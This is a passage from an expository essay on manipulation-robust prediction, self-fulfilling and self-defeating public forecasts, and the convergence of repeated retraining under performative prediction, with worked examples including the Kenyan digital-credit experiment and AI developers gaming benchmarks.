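If the statistician knows the costs, the statistician can solve the problem more directly. This means working out how people would respond to each candidate rule, changing the training data accordingly, and picking the rule with the smallest error on its changed data. Hennessy and Goodhart prove that this procedure is manipulation-proof. It lowers the rule's constant term when costs depend on the absolute size of a change, and lowers the slopes when they depend on the percentage change. Hennessy and Goodhart also show that standard cross-validation does not detect the bias from manipulation, because the held-back data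 used to test the rule has not been manipulated either.

Matters are harder if, as with the developers in that example, people differ in how easily they can manipulate the data and the statistician cannot see who is who. The developers' scores were q + w·a, quality plus gaming, and a had variance v. Suppose that readers estimate quality as w times the score, minus a constant that removes the average effect of gaming. Their expected squared error is

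(1 − w)² + w⁴v.

The first term is the error from underweighting real differences in quality. The second comes from differences in gaming, which enter the estimate as w²·a. With v = 1, the candidates compare as follows.

| Weight on the score | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 1.00 |

A weight of 1, which would be correct for clean scores, is no better than ignoring the scores. The best weight is about 0.59. Developers still game the benchmark at this weight, but less than at a weight of 1, and the score explains 74% of the variance in quality instead of 50%.

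### The experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested rules of this kind on real people, the first such test they know of. They studied digital credit in Kenya, where many lenders use data on applicants' phone use to decide whom to lend to. At the time of the study, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan. Borrowers have learned to exploit this system. Bloomberg reported that one man used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

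Financial regulations did not allow the researchers to lend money, so they paid people according to what an app inferred about them. They recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi, whose phones ran an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use. Each week, the app gave every participant a task of one of these kinds:

- In control weeks, participants received a flat payment however they used their phones. This showed their natural behaviour.
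- In simple weeks, the app paid for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviour and the amount at random, so they could estimate how much it costs people to change each behaviour.
- In complex weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. The researchers varied at random whether the app used a standard lasso rule or one that allowed for manipulation, and whether participants could see the formula.

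Some behaviours were much easier to change than others. According to the online appendix by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), the cost parameter was 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. By their formula, a payment of one cent per action would lead a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week but make only 2 more calls. In an earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability also found it 2.5 times easier to change their behaviour than a person at the 10th.

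These estimates changed the rule for guessing income. People with high incomes made more calls and sent fewer texts, so the standard rule added 0.625 cents for each call and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The robust rule still added 0.542 cents for each call but subtracted only 0.107 cents for each text, since anyone can easily send fewer texts. It also subtracted 0.121 cents for each evening text.

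The 2020 version reports the average prediction errors for income, intelligence and phone activity together:

| | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Robust rule | $3.80 | $4.31 |

When the formula was disclosed, the robust rule's error was 13% lower than the standard rule's. In the 2025 version, disclosure made the standard rule perform 23% worse (standard error 5.9 points), and the loss with the robust rule was 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points).

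This is good evidence that the method can work, but the test was modest. Twelve phone behaviours together explained only 2.4% of the variance in income to begin with. The comparison of disclosed rules used 468 person-weeks of data. Participants who saw the income formula made about 12 more calls a week, but with a standard error of 9, so even the direction of their response is uncertain. Participants also faced these tasks a week at a time, and people with months to practise might find easier ways to manipulate the formula. The researchers tried to allow for this by holding focus groups on how to manipulate each behaviour and discussing the methods with participants at the start.

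The results also qualify Lucas's conclusion that governments should announce their rules because only then can anyone predict how people will respond. In Kenya, the researchers could predict the response to a disclosed rule fairly well, but disclosing it still made the decisions less accurate.

Björkegren and colleagues also simulated a harsher case, in which half of the people could manipulate their behaviour ten times as easily as the rest. A standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on unmanipulated data and 4,198 once people responded to it, and repeatedly refitting it never fixed the problem. The robust rule was stable, with an error of 6.86. The simulation's parameters imply that guessing the average for everyone would give an error of about 10, so the robust rule explained only about 31% of the variance. The standard rule would have explained about 97% if nobody had manipulated their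 behaviour.

### What one would need to know about AI developers

To do the same, a benchmark designer would first need scores from developers with no reason to game the benchmark. The control weeks provided the equivalent data in Kenya. But developers of AI models usually know the main benchmarks before they start training. Models finished before a benchmark existed would give clean scores, but those scores would cover only older models.

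The designer would also need to know how much it costs to raise a score without raising ability, and how much this cost varies between developers. In Kenya, the estimates came from thousands of person-weeks of random payments. There are far fewer leading AI developers, nobody can assign their rewards at random, and they keep most of their training spending secret. Outsiders could estimate a typical cost by training a model that anyone can download on practice data for one benchmark and recording how many points each dollar adds. But this would not show how much the cost varies between developers, and that variation causes the loss of information. In the example with the weights, readers who believe that v is 1 when it is really 4 will choose a weight of 0.59 and have an error of 0.65. With the right value, they would choose 0.42 and have an error of 0.46.

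Rough estimates of manipulation costs may be enough to improve a disclosed rule. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including academics and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The costs implied by these guesses were too low but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured ones. The 2026 appendix also tests costs estimated from a survey with hypothetical questions. In the survey, calls were 1.4 times as costly to manipulate as texts, while the ratio in the experiment was about 14. Even so, the researchers' model predicted an error of $3.64 for a disclosed income rule based on the survey, compared with $3.59 using the measured costs and $3.88 for the standard rule. The survey estimates therefore captured about four-fifths of the predicted gain.

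A simulation in the 2020 version is less encouraging. When the assumed costs were twice the true ones and left out the links between behaviours, the error was 10.8, far below the 3,961 of a rule that ignored manipulation but slightly above the error from guessing the average for everyone. A survey of AI developers would also have a problem that the survey in Kenya did not, because a developer who expects the answers to affect how readers weigh its scores has a reason to claim that gaming is difficult.

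Some of what developers do in response to a benchmark also improves their models. Björkegren and colleagues leave such cases out of their model, and give the example of a student who learns the subject by studying for a test. To set the right weights, the designer would have to know how much each kind of effort adds to the score and how much to ability.

Finally, the costs would have to stay the same, as deep parameters should. The cost of sending a text in Nairobi probably changes slowly. The cost of preparing a model for a benchmark depends on the price of computing and on training methods, which change quickly and for reasons unrelated to how anyone uses the scores. Lucas accepted that technology can make parameters drift in this way. If gaming became easier mainly for some developers, the designer would have to keep re-estimating the costs. One proposal avoids having to estimate the costs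 by giving every model the same task-specific training before evaluators compare scores, in the hope that the ranking does not depend on who had prepared for the test.

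## The view that a public forecast can still come true

Anyone who designs a manipulation-proof rule has to predict how people will react to it. In *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("economic forecasting"), the economist Oskar Morgenstern (1928) argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast change their plans and so change the outcome. If the forecaster adjusts the forecast to allow for this, people will react to the adjusted forecast, and the forecaster will have to adjust it again, without end. Morgenstern compared the problem to Professor Moriarty's pursuit of Sherlock Holmes, in which each man's best move depends on what he thinks the other expects.

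According to the blog post *It Is “In Principle” Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020), Morgenstern also thought that economic data were too scarce and too mixed for statistical inference. That objection applies to any forecast, published or not. The argument about reactions applies only to public forecasts, but it would hold even if the forecaster had perfect data.

### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

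Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, both published in 1954, replied that a forecaster can look for a fixed point instead of adjusting the forecast endlessly. A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it.

Grunberg and Modigliani studied the market for a commodity. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarises their model as p = R(P), where P is the price that the forecaster publishes, p is the price that results, and R describes the reaction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that farmers plant more of a crop when they expect a high price, and that the price at harvest is

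p = 12 − 0.5P,

where P is the price they expect. If they expect £10 because that was last year's price, the harvest is large and the price is £7. An economist who foresees this and tells nobody has made a correct private forecast. If the economist publishes £7 and the farmers believe it, they plant less and the price is £8.50. Publishing £8.50 leads to £7.75. But publishing £8 leads to 12 − 4 = £8.

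In this example the corrections get closer and closer to £8, but a correct forecast can exist even if a forecaster who keeps correcting never reaches it. If the farmers reacted more strongly, so that p = 20 − 1.5P, the corrections would run £7, £9.50, £5.75, £11.38 and swing further and further from £8, yet a forecast of £8, the fixed point, would still be correct. According to Grunberg and Modigliani's *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), the philosopher Roger Buck made the mistake in 1963 of thinking that a correct forecast exists because the corrections converge.

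Simon's case was an election. Voters who see a poll may shift towards the party that leads (the "bandwagon effect") or towards one that trails (the "underdog effect"), as Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, explain. Suppose that there are two candidates and that one of them receives a share of the vote equal to

0.4 + 0.3p,

where p is the share that voters expect. This is a bandwagon effect, since higher expectations bring more votes. Before any poll appears, voters expect 0.40, so the candidate would get 0.52. A pollster who finds this out and publishes 0.52 raises expectations, and the candidate gets 0.556. The forecast is 3.6 points too low only because the pollster published it. To find the correct forecast, set it equal to the vote it produces: p = 0.4 + 0.3p, so 0.7p = 0.4 and p is about 0.571. Publishing 0.571 yields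 0.571.

With an underdog effect, a correct forecast can change who wins. If the vote is 0.64 − 0.3p and voters again expect 0.40 at first, the candidate would win with 0.52 without a public forecast. The only correct public forecast is 0.492, which means the candidate narrowly loses.

Real polls probably have much weaker effects than these. *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967) cites a review that found some evidence that polls and early results have small effects on elections, but no evidence of a large net effect. A later survey experiment, *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?*, found a bandwagon effect and no underdog effect.

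### Why a correct forecast exists

Both replies rely on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The theorem requires that the outcome have a lower and an upper limit and that the reaction to the forecast be continuous, meaning that a very small change in the forecast causes only a very small change in the outcome.

Let V(p) be the share of the vote a candidate receives after a public forecast of p. Vote shares lie between 0 and 1, so V(p) − p is at least zero when p is 0 and at most zero when p is 1. If V is continuous, this difference cannot jump over zero as p rises from 0 to 1, so it equals zero at some forecast, and that forecast is correct. Brouwer's theorem extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the price and output of a crop.

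The limits matter because without them the outcome can always exceed the forecast. Suppose firms always raise their prices by one percentage point more than the inflation forecast. A forecast of 5% leads to 6% inflation, a forecast of 6% leads to 7%, and no forecast is correct. If something prevented inflation from going above 20%, a forecast of 20% would be correct.

The theorem guarantees at least one correct forecast, but there may be several. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who want to avoid a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If all the depositors are trackers and believe the forecaster, a forecast of a run and a forecast of calm can both come true. The forecaster then effectively chooses the outcome. A correct public forecast may be possible even if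 nobody could have made a correct private one.

In the conclusion that Rochberg quotes, Grunberg and Modigliani say only that if someone can make a correct private forecast, a correct public one also exists. They did not claim that economic forecasting is easy. They considered their two conditions sufficient but not necessary, and thought that the real world normally meets them. In *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), Grunberg still claimed this for most self-defeating forecasts, but not all.

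### Doubts about the theorem's reach

Palacio-Vera points out that to find the fixed point, a forecaster must know the whole function R, including how far people believe the forecast. If voters' expectations in the bandwagon example move only halfway from 0.40 to the published figure, publishing 0.571 yields a result of 0.546, and the correct forecast is 0.541. A forecaster may therefore never find the correct forecast even though one exists.

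The cosmologist John Barrow also objected, in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, that the theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". Vote totals do change only in whole steps, but this makes little difference unless many voters switch at the same forecast level. In an electorate of 1,000, for example, the formula gives 571.3 votes after a forecast of 0.571, and the nearest possible result, 571 votes, matches the forecast.

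In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. In this model, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

### When the reaction jumps

Decisions with a cut-off can make many people switch at the same point. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counsellors, who often give extra attention to pupils whose predicted probability of graduating is below some threshold. In an extreme version, a pupil graduates only if the published probability is below one half, because only then does a counsellor step in. Any forecast below one half, such as 0.3, is then too low because the pupil graduates, and any other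 forecast, such as 0.9, is too high because the pupil drops out. No fixed point exists, because the actual probability of graduating jumps from 1 to 0 when the forecast reaches one half.

The school can still be right on average if it picks the forecast at random. Suppose it publishes 0.49 for half these pupils and 0.51 for the rest. The average forecast is 0.50, and half the pupils graduate. But every pupil with a forecast of 0.49 graduates and no pupil with 0.51 does, so anyone who sorts the pupils by exact forecast will find that each forecast was wrong by 0.51. Someone who rounds the forecasts to one decimal place will see a single group with a forecast of 0.5, half of whom graduated.

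Statisticians call a forecaster calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, prove that a randomised method can come as close to this as one likes in the long run, even if an opponent who knows all the earlier forecasts chooses the weather. The method works because the opponent cannot know the next random draw. The counsellors have an advantage over this opponent because they see each forecast before they act, so the school's forecasts are right only after rounding.

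### Perdomo's result

Perdomo studies forecasts that may change the outcome but not the facts used to make them. A forecast of heart disease may change a patient's treatment, for example, but not the patient's age or smoking history. Perdomo calls a forecast performatively multicalibrated if its errors nearly cancel out in the data that arise after publication, both overall and under every check on a chosen list. In symbols,

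|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every check c on the list.

Here x stands for the known facts about a person, p for the forecast, y for the outcome, ε for a small permitted error, and E for the average. A check c gives each case a weight. If c is 1 for girls and 0 for boys, the condition is that the forecasts for girls are right on average. If the only check gives every case a weight of 1, the condition is that the average forecast equals the average outcome, which is what Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani had in mind. In the school example, the left-hand side is the absolute value of 0.255 × (c(0.49) − c(0.51)), which is close to zero for any check that gives 0.49 and 0.51 nearly the same weight.

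The theorems of 1954 show that a correct forecast exists but not how to find it. Perdomo gives a practical method. The forecaster publishes forecasts one case at a time and records each outcome. For each possible next forecast, the forecaster adds up the past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to those for similar people and for past forecasts near that figure. If forecasts near 1 have been too low by this measure, the forecaster publishes 1. Otherwise, if forecasts near 0 have been too high, the forecaster publishes 0. In all other cases, the forecaster publishes a figure for which the sum is zero. In the school example, the forecasts would end up hovering around one half. After n cases the forecaster has n forecasting rules, one from each round, and from then on picks one of them at random for each new person.

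If the list contains k checks that vary continuously with the forecast, then with probability 1 − δ the error under every check is at most

√(k/n) + 4√((log k + log(1/δ))/n).

With 10 checks and 10,000 cases, this limit is about 0.12 at 95% probability, which is not very useful. With a million cases, it is about 0.012. The limit shrinks at the same rate as in ordinary statistics, where forecasts have no effect on outcomes.

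Perdomo's method requires outcomes to lie within a fixed range, but unlike the theorems of 1954, it does not require people's reactions to vary continuously with the forecast. The forecaster also does not need to know the function R, which answers much of Palacio-Vera's complaint. The method needs many cases, however, so it suits a school system with thousands of pupils better than national elections, which a country holds only every few years.

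The final rule also assumes that people keep reacting in the same way, but they may not once they learn that the school draws its forecasts at random. A forecaster who keeps updating after every case can stay calibrated even if reactions keep changing, because the guarantee for the updating stage holds even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

### Calibrated and uninformative

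However, calibration is worth less than it may seem. Perdomo gives an example with a single event to forecast and no facts about individuals. If the forecast p is at most 0.5, the event happens with probability p + 0.01, and if p is higher, it happens with probability p − 0.01. No single forecast is therefore correct. Yet a forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it passes every continuous check, to within an error that shrinks as the two numbers get closer. The expected squared errors for several forecasts are as follows.

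| Forecast | Probability of the event | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Random, at or just above 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The calibrated forecast has the largest error of all. It is nearly the same every time, while the event happens half the time, so it explains none of the variance in outcomes. In performative prediction terms, it is stable because no other forecast fits the resulting data better. But it is far from optimal, since a forecaster who always published 0 or always published 1 would be wrong in only one case in a hundred.

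Foster and Vohra describe a more ordinary way for a calibrated forecast to be uninformative. If dry and wet days alternate, a constant 50% forecast of rain is calibrated. Forecasts of 10% on dry days and 90% on wet days would be more useful, though not calibrated. Checking odd and even days separately shows that the constant forecast misses the pattern. Perdomo's example has no such pattern, because publishing the 50% forecast makes the event close to a coin toss.

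The forecaster cannot choose what to publish instead on accuracy alone. In the example, forecasts of 0 and 1 are equally accurate, but if the event were a pupil's graduation, one would be better for the pupil than the other.

A cleverer test of forecasters would not solve the problem of uninformative forecasts. Foster and Vohra report a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that give a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts and that anyone who knows the true probabilities will very probably pass. Someone who knows any such test but nothing about the subject can pass it with the same probability by randomising their forecasts. Such a test is therefore a measure that people can game.

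### What carries over to a test score

The theorems apply fairly directly to a forecast of a benchmark score. Suppose someone predicts that the best model will reach 80% on a benchmark by December. Developers may work harder on the benchmark because of the prediction, or turn to something else if they think a rival will reach 80% first. The score lies between 0 and 100%, and anyone can look it up in December. If the developers' reaction to the forecast is continuous, some forecast will be correct. But a forecast can be correct even if the score no longer measures ability.

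Perdomo's guarantee does not cover the use of the score to estimate a model's ability. Readers never observe the ability, so they cannot compute the errors that Perdomo's method needs. Gaming also changes the evidence (the score) and not the ability, whereas in Perdomo's setting the outcome responds to the forecast and the evidence stays the same.

This view could apply to a leaderboard that people read as a forecast of which models will be popular, because usage is observable. If buyers simply choose whatever ranks first, the forecast would come true whichever model was at the top, so its success would not show which model was best. In the general theory of performative prediction, publishing a rule can change both the evidence and the outcome, but the standard results on reaching a stable rule assume that small changes to the rule cause only small changes in the data.

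## Performative prediction: when repeated retraining settles

When a predictive model becomes less accurate, its owner usually refits it to newer data. If using the model changed the data, using the new version will change the data again. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this process stops. Unlike Morgenstern's forecaster, who corrected a single public number, the model's owner refits a rule that makes a separate prediction for each person.

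### The framework

A rule has a list of parameters θ, such as the weights that a bank puts on each fact about a loan applicant. Each case z consists of the facts x and the outcome y. The distribution map D gives, for every θ, the distribution of cases D(θ) that arises once the rule θ is in use. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the rule does on one case, for example by its squared error. The average loss of a rule on the data that it produces is its performative risk:

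PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ).

Here θ appears twice, because it determines both the predictions and the data. An owner who retrains ignores the second role. The owner takes the data from the last rule as given and picks the best fit to them:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises E_{z∼D(θ_t)} ℓ(z; θ).

A rule is performatively stable if refitting it to data collected while it is in use returns the same rule, so anyone can test for stability by collecting that data and refitting. In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable rules to echo chambers, since the data never contradict them.

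Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin. A feature x is either 1 or −1, the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μx + εθx, and a rule predicts that probability as ½ + θx. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. Before the rule is in use, the best fit is θ = 0.2, which predicts a 70% chance of heads when x = 1. Using the rule raises the true probability to 74%. Repeated refitting gives θ = 0.24, then 0.248 and 0.2496, approaching μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At that value, the rule predicts 75% when x = 1 and the coin lands heads 75% of the time, though θ = ⅓ would have a lower performative risk.

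### The convergence theorem

Whether retraining settles depends on how far the data move and how strongly the best fit reacts. The theorem measures these with three numbers.

The sensitivity ε limits the movement of the data. If two rules differ by some distance, the distributions they produce may differ by at most ε times that distance:

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that cases must move to turn one distribution into the other.

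The other two numbers describe the loss. A loss is γ-strongly convex if it curves upwards in θ everywhere at least as much as a parabola with second derivative γ. It is β-smooth if its slope in θ changes by at most β when a case moves by one unit. (Perdomo and colleagues also limit how fast the slope changes with θ, but the proof by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner does not need this assumption.) The squared error (y − θ)² has slope 2(θ − y), so γ and β are both 2.

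If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable rule θ_PS, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. After t rounds,

‖θ_t − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^t × ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖.

If εβ/γ is 0.5, seven rounds of retraining reduce the rule's distance from the stable rule to less than a hundredth of its original value. The same reduction may take 44 rounds if εβ/γ is 0.9.

The proof compares what happens after two different rules, θ and θ′. Let G(θ) be the best fit to the data that θ produces.

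1. At G(θ′), the average loss on the data from θ′ has a slope of zero, because G(θ′) is its minimum.
2. The data from θ lie at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ away, so the slope at the same point on these data is at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.
3. The slope rises by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum. The minimum on the data from θ, which is G(θ), therefore lies within (βε/γ)‖θ − θ′‖ of G(θ′).

If βε/γ is below 1, each refit shrinks the distance between any two rules to at most βε/γ times its previous value. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there is exactly one fixed point and that repeated refitting converges to it, whereas Brouwer's theorem proves only that a fixed point exists.

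### What goes wrong outside the condition

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions does not hold. Each of their counterexamples uses only one parameter.

In one example, the loss is (y − θ)² and the outcome y is 1 + εθ, so each round of retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. A rule is stable if retraining leaves θ unchanged. With ε = 0.5, retraining from θ = 0 gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and the values approach 2. With ε = 1, θ grows by 1 every round and no stable rule exists. With ε = 1.5, a stable rule exists at θ = −2, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 2.5 and 4.75, and the values grow without limit.

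In another example, the loss is βyθ, where β is a positive constant, θ is between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is ε times the deployed θ. For any given nonzero outcome, the loss is linear in θ, so its minimum is at one end of the range. If the deployed θ is positive, the outcome is positive and retraining picks −1. The outcome then becomes negative, so the next retraining picks 1. The rule keeps jumping between −1 and 1 forever, even if ε is tiny. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that for retraining to settle, the improvement from refitting has to outweigh the harm from the shift it causes, and a loss without enough curvature does not ensure this.

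A loss with a sharp corner can also make the best fit jump after a small change in the data. Finally, the data themselves may jump after a small change in θ, as in a case like that of the school whose counsellors step in below a cut-off. There the outcome is 1 if θ is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining makes θ alternate between 0 and 1.

The limit γ/β is a worst case. It doesn't depend on whether people's response pushes the data in the same direction as the rule or against it, but that direction affects what the owner can do about instability. The farmers in the last section pushed against the forecast, so if they reacted too strongly, each correction overshot by more than the last. A forecaster could have stopped this by moving only part of the way to each new correction. Smaller steps don't help in the example with ε = 1.5, where the outcome moves in the same direction as the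 forecast, but further. Moving halfway each time still multiplies the distance from −2 by 1.25 per round.

One remedy for such a response is to penalise large parameters, which increases γ. If the owner adds θ² to the loss in that example, each retraining replaces θ with 0.5 + 0.75θ, and θ converges to 2. The rule is then stable but has a permanent error of 2, because it predicts 2 while the outcome is 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4.

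### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues simulated retraining with data on 18,357 people from a credit-scoring competition on the website Kaggle. About 45% of them had defaulted on a loan. In the simulation, a bank predicts default from ten features using logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, and refits its rule after each round of applications.

Applicants know the rule and want a low predicted risk. They can change three of the features: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open, and how many real-estate loans they hold. Changing a feature by d takes effort d²/(2ε), the same form as the effort of gaming in the earlier example. Each applicant therefore changes these features by −εθ, where θ is the vector of the bank's weights on them. The applicant's probability of default stays the same. The ease of manipulation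 ε is also the sensitivity of the distribution map.

The experiments used values of ε that included 0.01 and 80. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. In a smaller version with only two features, the rule swung back and forth at a high ε. The theorem guarantees convergence only when ε is below γ/β, or about 0.027 (γ was 1,000/18,357, or 0.054, and β was at least 2). Of the values tried for retraining, only 0.01 meets this condition.

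The simulation used data on real applicants but assumed how they would respond. It also assumed that they were all equally good at manipulation, so v, the variance in ease of gaming in the benchmark example, was zero and the differences between applicants remained. The simulation therefore tests whether the rule settles, but provides little evidence about whether manipulation destroys information.

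### Readers who keep refitting the weight

In the benchmark example, readers have so far chosen the weight w that they put on the score only once. Suppose that they now refit it after every round, using whatever they have since learned about the models' true quality. (Whether readers of real benchmarks ever learn this is a separate matter.) The best-fitting weight is the covariance of score and quality divided by the variance of the score:

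new w = 1 / (1 + v·w²).

With v = 1 and a first weight of 1, the weights are

1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.610, 0.729, …

and they approach 0.682. Trust in the score and gaming rise and fall in turn, but each swing is smaller than the last, and 0.682 is an equilibrium.

The new weight equals the share of the variance in quality that the score explains, so at the fixed point the score explains 68.2% of that variance. This is more than the 50% it explains after the first step, but less than the 74% it explains at a weight of 0.59, which minimises readers' error.

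The theorem does not cover this example because the loss has no curvature for a developer who scores zero, whose error is the same at every weight. But the contraction argument still works when applied directly to the formula. Near the fixed point w*, each refit multiplies the remaining distance by the derivative of 1/(1 + v·w²), which at w* equals −2(1 − w*). With v = 1 this is −0.64. The minus sign produces the swings, which shrink as long as w* is above one half. Since w* is also the share of variance explained, plain refitting settles only if the score at the fixed point explains at least half of the variance in quality.

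When v exceeds 4, retraining no longer settles, and the weights end up alternating between two values that add up to 1 and have a product of 1/v. At v = 8, these are 0.854 and 0.146. When readers use 0.854, heavy gaming means the score explains only 14.6% of the variance. When they then cut the weight to 0.146, gaming nearly stops and the score explains 85.4%, but they now barely use it. Their expected squared error alternates between 4.27 and 0.73, averaging 2.5, compared with 1 if they ignored the score.

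The cycle stops if readers move only halfway from the old weight to the refitted one. At v = 8, the weights are then 1, 0.556, 0.422 and 0.417, and they settle at 0.418, where the error is 0.58. Near the fixed point, each round at least halves the remaining distance, whatever v is. This works because developers' response to a higher weight lowers the refitted weight, just as the farmers' response worked against the forecast.

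### Responses that build up over time

The original framework has no memory. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, people react to each rule as if it were the first that anyone had used. But a loan applicant who has opened credit lines to satisfy one rule still has them when the next rule arrives. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the new distribution of cases depend on the previous distribution as well as on the rule, with the same sensitivity ε to both. Retraining then converges if

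ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

With squared error, memory in the population lowers the limit on ε from 1 to ½. The paper's example shows that the stricter limit is necessary. In it, the outcome is 1 plus ε times the sum of the last outcome and the forecast. Retraining sets the forecast equal to the last outcome, so each change in the forecast is 2ε times the previous one. With ε = 0.6, the changes grow by 20% a round, whereas a population without memory would settle.

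In the example by Brown and colleagues, past outcomes reinforce the forecast, but memory can also dampen an overreaction. Suppose that the developers in the benchmark example start with no gaming and move only halfway to their new level of gaming each round, while readers refit in full. At v = 8 the weights are 1, 0.333, 0.419 and 0.417, and they settle at 0.418, so slow developers stop the cycle just as cautious readers do.

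Groups may also learn about a new rule at different speeds. Brown and colleagues repeated the credit simulation with three copies of the population. One responded to the current rule, another to the rule from one round earlier, and the slowest to the rule from two rounds earlier. The bank either retrained every round or waited three rounds for everyone to catch up. Both methods settled with ε at 1 and at 25, far above the limit of 0.027 in the original simulation. Retraining every round settled sooner but took more refits. Over the first ten rounds, the quickest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest if the bank retrained every round, and 2.09% more if it waited. All three groups eventually had the same rate.

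### Several learners at once

Several organisations often predict the same thing. Hedge funds, for example, forecast the same prices and move them by trading. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study n learners who predict one outcome from the same features. Each learner i has an influence λ_i, and the outcome moves against its prediction in proportion to λ_i. The total influence is L = λ_1 + … + λ_n. At each step, learners adjust their weights in the direction that would have reduced their last error, rather than refitting completely. A learning rate η sets the size of the adjustment.

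If no feature duplicates the others, this model has a single stable point, which is also optimal. The learners reach it if their learning rates are small enough for the given influences. But if they all keep the same fixed learning rate and L becomes large enough, the weights can behave chaotically, even with only two features. Chaos here means that the system has cycles of every length, and that there is an infinite set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close but never stay together.

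The chaos comes from overshooting. Piliouras and Yu simulate a case in which the stable weight on one feature is 0.7. With a learning rate η of 0.05, L = 14 and a starting weight of 0.2, their formula gives 0.20, 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47. The weight returns to 0.7 after a small disturbance only if η(1 + L) is below about 0.48, and here it is 0.75. With smaller learning rates, the simulated weights converge.

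An influence of 14 is very large: the outcome moves 14 units against each unit of the prediction. Piliouras and Yu argue that a growing number of learners could reach this total however small their steps are. This holds if every newcomer adds to the total influence. If newcomers instead take influence from existing learners, as when funds compete for the same capital, L and the system's behaviour stay the same.

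The same result applies to a single learner with enough influence, so it does not require competition. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) restates a theorem that several learners can still converge to a unique equilibrium when each retrains on its own data. With only one learner, the theorem's conditions reduce to those of Perdomo and colleagues.

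### Weaker conditions and a weaker kind of stability

A stable rule may still exist when the sensitivity ε is above the limit γ/β. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one does if the parameters have a limited range, the loss is convex and continuous, and ε is finite. However, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that computing a stable rule to high precision is PPAD-hard even when εβ/γ is only just above 1. That makes it at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, and nobody knows a fast method for that.

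*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this obstacle by allowing a mixture of rules. After using T rules in turn, the owner picks one of them at random for each later use. This mixture is stable if no single rule would have a lower average loss than the mixture on the data that the mixture produces.

Their theorem uses regret, which after T rounds is the total loss of the rules the owner used minus the total loss that the best single rule would have had on the same data. If regret grows more slowly than T, the mixture of those rules is stable on average to within regret divided by T. This holds for any distribution map, including one that jumps, because the mixture uses the same rules that produced the owner's data. The data it meets will therefore resemble the owner's data, apart from chance. So if no other rule would have done much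 better on the owner's data, none will do much better on the new data.

Plain retraining does not keep regret low. In the cycle at v = 8, readers had an average error of 2.5, while a constant weight of 0.25 would have had an error of 0.75 on the same scores. This gap never closes, because readers look only at the latest round. Refitting to all past data avoids the problem if the loss is strongly convex. In the example where the outcome is 1 below one half and 0 above it, plain retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If the owner uses the whole history and counts exactly one half as low, the rule goes

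0, 1, 0.5, 0.667, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.571, …

and closes in on one half. Readers at v = 8 who pool all past scores, after removing each round's average, get the weights 1, 0.111, 0.198, 0.263 and 0.309, which climb slowly towards 0.418.

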